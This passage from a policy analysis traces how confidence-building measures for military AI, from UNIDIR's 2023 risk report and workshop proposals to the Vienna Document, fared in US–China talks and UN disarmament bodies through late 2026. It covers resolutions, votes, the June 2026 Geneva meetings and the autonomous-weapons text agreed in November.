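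Each measure has limits, according to the workshop proceedings. A hotline is useless if nobody answers, and China's military refused a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. With incident sharing, it is unclear what counts as an incident and why anyone would report one. System cards are hard for outsiders to check, and a military might exaggerate or understate its model's abilities.

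System cards could, however, help with the gap in Puscas's list, because Shoker and colleagues wanted the cards for military models to cover over-reliance by operators. They recount how the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, after its Aegis combat system misidentified the plane. The commander of another American ship nearby had correctly concluded that the plane was civilian, but he trusted Aegis more than his own judgement and kept quiet.

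A third approach is to adapt an existing agreement. In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto (2025), who works at the Conflict Prevention Centre of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), recommends borrowing from the current version of the OSCE's Vienna Document. Miotto assumes that states will not let rivals inspect their AI software and that nobody yet knows how to verify it reliably, and therefore recommends measures that deal with hardware. A government may also care more about why a neighbour has stationed an AI-guided drone near the border than about how well the drone's software works.

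The document contains procedures that states could use for this. States exchange defence plans and budgets, and could include spending on military AI. A state whose forces are involved in a dangerous incident is supposed to explain it to the others through a named contact. States also have to demonstrate new types of major weapons to one another, so an army could show an armoured vehicle steering itself without revealing the code. Miotto leaves out the provisions on observing military activities, judging them too intrusive.

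The incident procedure seems the most useful part, and it fits the case of the stray drone almost exactly. Demonstrations are less reassuring, because an army will choose conditions in which its vehicle works, and the vehicle's brittleness shows in other conditions. China is also not in the OSCE, although Miotto encourages states outside the region to copy the measures.

### What governments have taken up

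Miotto thought the OSCE was unlikely to update the Vienna Document soon because Russia's war against Ukraine had destroyed so much trust. The clearest progress has been between the United States and China. In September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a communication channel for serious incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Lonergan classes both as CBMs because they include no enforcement or verification and restrict neither country's AI (*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026).

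EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) describes a channel for serious incidents with each country's advanced models. The two governments were still developing it in mid-November. It resembles the hotlines and incident sharing of the OpenAI–Berkeley workshop, though the negotiators may not have got the idea there. The agreement that Horowitz and Scharre had in mind would instead set rules for drones and ships. The two governments also planned to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, which is close to one of Puscas's suggestions.

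The announcements support the workshop's reply about definitions, because the United States and China agreed on the channel despite disagreeing about what to call the technology. President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", and the White House said both sides had agreed to use it, but the Chinese version, which ChinaTechNews quotes in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. However, Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel, a question Shoker and colleagues had also left open three years earlier.

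Horowitz and Scharre had also suggested that nuclear powers agree to keep launch decisions strictly under human control. The United States and China affirmed this principle in November 2024 (Lonergan). Two years later, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions more generally (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). These are political statements, and Perry World House observes that governments have yet to make formal commitments to renounce AI launch decisions. Neither side has explained how the broader promise will work, according to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

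## What have UN disarmament bodies done with these ideas?

UN bodies have discussed nearly all the risks in Puscas's 2023 report and have often mentioned confidence-building measures (CBMs), but there is little sign that they took either from the report. States were arguing about CBMs for autonomous weapons before UNIDIR began its project, and the works known to cite the report are research papers, not UN decisions.

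### The talks on autonomous weapons

States raised CBMs with the GGE on LAWS before UNIDIR published either the framing paper or the 2023 report. In the notes to the 2024 report, Puscas cites several papers from 2022 in which they did so. The group's chair put CBMs on the timetable for the session of 6–10 March 2023, three months after the framing paper came out and seven months before the 2023 report.

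States disagreed about how CBMs relate to a treaty. Pakistan insisted that CBMs cannot replace binding rules. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 mostly developing countries, had made a similar point in 2022, as had a smaller group of states that proposed a road map towards a treaty. In a July 2022 paper, Russia described CBMs as part of regional and global collective security and did not tie them to a treaty. Türkiye wanted to start with CBMs to create better conditions for later steps.

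The United Kingdom, which doubted that a treaty could replace CBMs, added that CBMs do not prevent one, and that states would still need CBMs to put a treaty into practice if they agreed on one. If the stray drone were built only for surveillance, for example, a treaty on weapons would not cover it, and the two neighbours would still need a way to talk about it.

The British and Pakistani positions are compatible in principle, since both leave room for a treaty with CBMs alongside it. They differ in practice over the years before a treaty exists, when CBMs may either help states reach one or give its opponents an excuse to go no further. Türkiye's position has some support from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 without first agreeing to limit their missiles.

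Pakistan could cite the group's own record. CBMs were on the timetable again in March 2024, but in July Puscas wrote that states had held no advanced multilateral discussions about what CBMs for AI might look like or who would take part. Almost every state could support CBMs in general, without having to name specific ones. Puscas also noticed that states' remarks on CBMs matched the positions they already held on a treaty, so the broad support did not mean those positions were converging.

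### The General Assembly and the Secretary-General's report

The GGE on LAWS deals only with weapons. The General Assembly first took up military AI as a whole in 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a web page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. Until then, governments had discussed it in smaller groups outside the UN.

The first result was UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 of 24 December 2024, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace*. In it, states list dangers including an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict, miscalculation, escalation and proliferation to non-state actors. The last three are also the three categories in Puscas's second cluster, risks to global security. States say little about the first cluster, risks of AI technology, mentioning biased data but not brittleness, attacks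 on AI systems or automation bias.

The resolution also excludes civilian AI, which Puscas included. It does not mention CBMs, but it encourages states to exchange good practices and lessons learned, which is close to one of Puscas's ten suggestions.

The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to collect the views of states and others. The resulting report, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (June 2025), reproduces replies from 31 states, the European Union, researchers, campaign groups and Microsoft. China and Russia replied by the April deadline, but the United States did not. UNIDIR also sent a submission.

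All six of Puscas's categories appear in the Secretary-General's summary of what states wrote. UNIDIR's submission, oddly, covers only five of them as risks.

| Category in the 2023 report | Resolution 79/239 | Secretary-General's summary | UNIDIR's submission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety failures | Not listed | Malfunctions, design flaws, unintended behaviour | Unpredictable outcomes from poor data |
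| Attacks on AI systems | Not listed | Cyberattacks, poisoned data | Adversarial attacks |
| Problems in how people use AI | Not listed | Automation bias, excessive trust | Not listed, though it recommends training |
| Miscalculation | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Escalation | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Proliferation | Listed | Listed | Listed |

The overlap is weak evidence of influence, because specialists already knew about these risks. RAND had described several of them in 2020. According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, states also named miscalculation, escalation and proliferation in a separate resolution on autonomous weapons in 2025. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin note in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that AI was on the agendas of many intergovernmental bodies in 2025, inside and outside the UN. States could therefore have picked up the vocabulary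 in many other places.

The Secretary-General's summary also includes legal and ethical concerns, which Puscas left out. The summary doesn't cite the 2023 report, but it cites UN documents rather than research, so its drafters probably wouldn't have cited the report even if they had used it.

The summary covers CBMs only briefly. It lists "Considering transparency and confidence-building measures" as one of 11 priorities that states gave for future talks, but it doesn't describe any measures. Guterres went slightly further in his own conclusions, encouraging states to develop CBMs regionally and arguing that regional organisations are uniquely equipped for this. A regional approach would suit two neighbours with a tense border, as in the drone scenario, better than it would suit the United States and China.

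Puscas ended the 2023 report with questions, including which forum would suit a dedicated process. States gave the Secretary-General conflicting answers. Several wanted a new process, such as a working group open to all UN members, while others thought this inappropriate for now. At UNIDIR's 2024 workshop, participants had found a new expert group the least acceptable option. Some states considered the GGE on LAWS the best place to discuss military AI, but others objected that its mandate is narrow and that not every country has joined the convention under which it meets.

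Several states suggested the UN Disarmament Commission as a forum. All UN members discuss disarmament there and make recommendations, but they do not negotiate treaties. The Commission was already working on "common understandings" about emerging technologies in international security. These resemble the shared vocabulary of risk that Puscas hoped to provide, but the two efforts seem to have been separate. Neither resolution 79/239 nor the Secretary-General's summary connects the Commission's talks with UNIDIR's project.

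Guterres sided with the states that wanted a dedicated process and recommended that the Assembly take concrete steps towards one. In resolution 80/58 of 1 December 2025, the Assembly decided only to hold a three-day meeting in Geneva for informal exchanges. UNODA was then to write a factual summary for the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security.

The First Committee had approved the text on 6 November by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The vote in the full Assembly was 167 to 5. According to the United Nations record, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

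Such a large majority matters less for CBMs than it would for a declaration of principle, because two of the largest military powers voted against even a three-day discussion. China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained.

Russia and the United States, which have the largest nuclear arsenals, also opposed a second resolution, on AI and nuclear weapons. In it, the Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. This demand is broader than the US–Chinese principle of November 2024 because it covers the systems around a launch decision as well as the decision itself. It also resembles the principles for high-risk uses in the 2024 list. Like other Assembly resolutions, this one does not bind states.

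### UNIDIR's role and the citations of Puscas

In its submission to the Secretary-General, UNIDIR recommended a UN platform for regular talks on military AI. States could use it to write common principles, turn these into voluntary norms and develop confidence-building measures, while regional organisations developed measures of their own. UNIDIR also advised each country to write a national strategy, review the legality of its systems, train its personnel and update its rules of engagement.

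Some of this matches the 2024 list, including the national strategies, the legal reviews and a possible code of conduct. UNIDIR wrote that the submission drew on all its work, but did not name any of Puscas's three publications. The submission was nearly as vague about CBMs as the states were. It called for "practical" measures to increase transparency and trust but gave no example, although UNIDIR had published ten suggestions nine months earlier. In July 2025, UNIDIR's longer road map, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications for International Peace*, set out ten steps towards governing military AI, again drawing on the institute's earlier research.

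UNIDIR also brings diplomats together. In March 2025 it held its first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics. *Trust by Design?* (Marijan, 2025), a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, describes the conference. In the closing panel, disarmament ambassadors from China, Italy, the Netherlands, Pakistan and South Korea agreed that states needed to build trust.

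China's ambassador, Shen Jian, complained that the United States was pressing its allies not to sell China technologies such as advanced semiconductors. CBMs can do little about a grievance like this, because they are meant to reduce misunderstanding and China objects to the export controls themselves.

Marijan's paper is one of the few works that clearly draw on UNIDIR's project. It cites the 2022 framing paper for the idea that states should start with easy steps, alone or in pairs, and make them multilateral later. Marijan also describes an autonomous drone that strays from its zone and looks like the start of an attack. The scenario closely resembles Puscas's, but Marijan credits nobody for it. Horowitz and Scharre had worried about such incidents before either of them.

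Marijan proposes, among other measures, an international registry, perhaps under the UN, to which states would report every year on AI in their armed forces, including accidents and near misses. Marijan expects pressure on the remaining countries to grow as more take part, but the record of the Biological Weapons Convention suggests otherwise.

The other known citations are in Garcia's 2026 chapter and in the 2024 report, where Puscas writes that the taxonomy provided a basis for discussing CBMs with states during the project's consultation. That consultation, which UNIDIR arranged, is the clearest documented case of governments using the taxonomy.

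Puscas's report may have had some influence that left no written record. The Netherlands and South Korea both help to fund UNIDIR's work on AI, and both have been active in the UN talks. A Dutch diplomat presented the draft of resolution 80/58 and told the First Committee that the subject had "only grown in relevance", according to a United Nations transcript. Officials in the two capitals may well have read the report, but the funding alone does not show that they used its findings.

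### The meetings of 2026

The exchanges the Assembly had ordered took place in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. They were the first UN gathering of this kind on military AI, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). The United States did not attend.

By then, the participants had real uses of AI in war to discuss. Experts described decision-support software that recommends courses of action to commanders, and automatic targeting systems such as Maven, which US forces had used earlier that year to help identify targets in Iran. Many participants warned that faster decisions leave less time for human judgement, that AI errors could do more damage, and that both increase the risk of unintended escalation and civilian deaths. In 2023, Puscas had described similar ways that speed and malfunctions could lead to escalation, mostly using invented scenarios.

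The participants considered responses ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Under the 2024 report's categories, an information exchange is a transparency measure and the pledge is a constraint. The participants reached no consensus, and Russia firmly opposed anything binding, but most agreed that more talks would be useful. The South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed spending the following months on possible next steps for the Assembly's autumn session.

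In October, ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported that the UN was launching an initiative to address "dire concerns" about the technology. In a separate vote, 163 states backed the 2026 General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, up from 156 for the 2025 resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

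On 21 November, after a week of negotiations in Geneva, 128 countries agreed on a text about autonomous weapons, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. They gave themselves two years to develop rules. These could be legally binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). A diplomat from a country that supports new laws called the outcome "disappointing" but said it "could have been much worse".

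The news coverage was about whether the rules would bind states, not about CBMs, but that choice will affect what CBMs are for. Optional rules would resemble the code of conduct on Puscas's list, and Pakistan and the Non-Aligned Movement could then say that a voluntary measure had replaced a treaty, as they had feared. If the rules are binding, states will have to decide how to implement them, and the United Kingdom argued in 2023 that states would still need CBMs for that.
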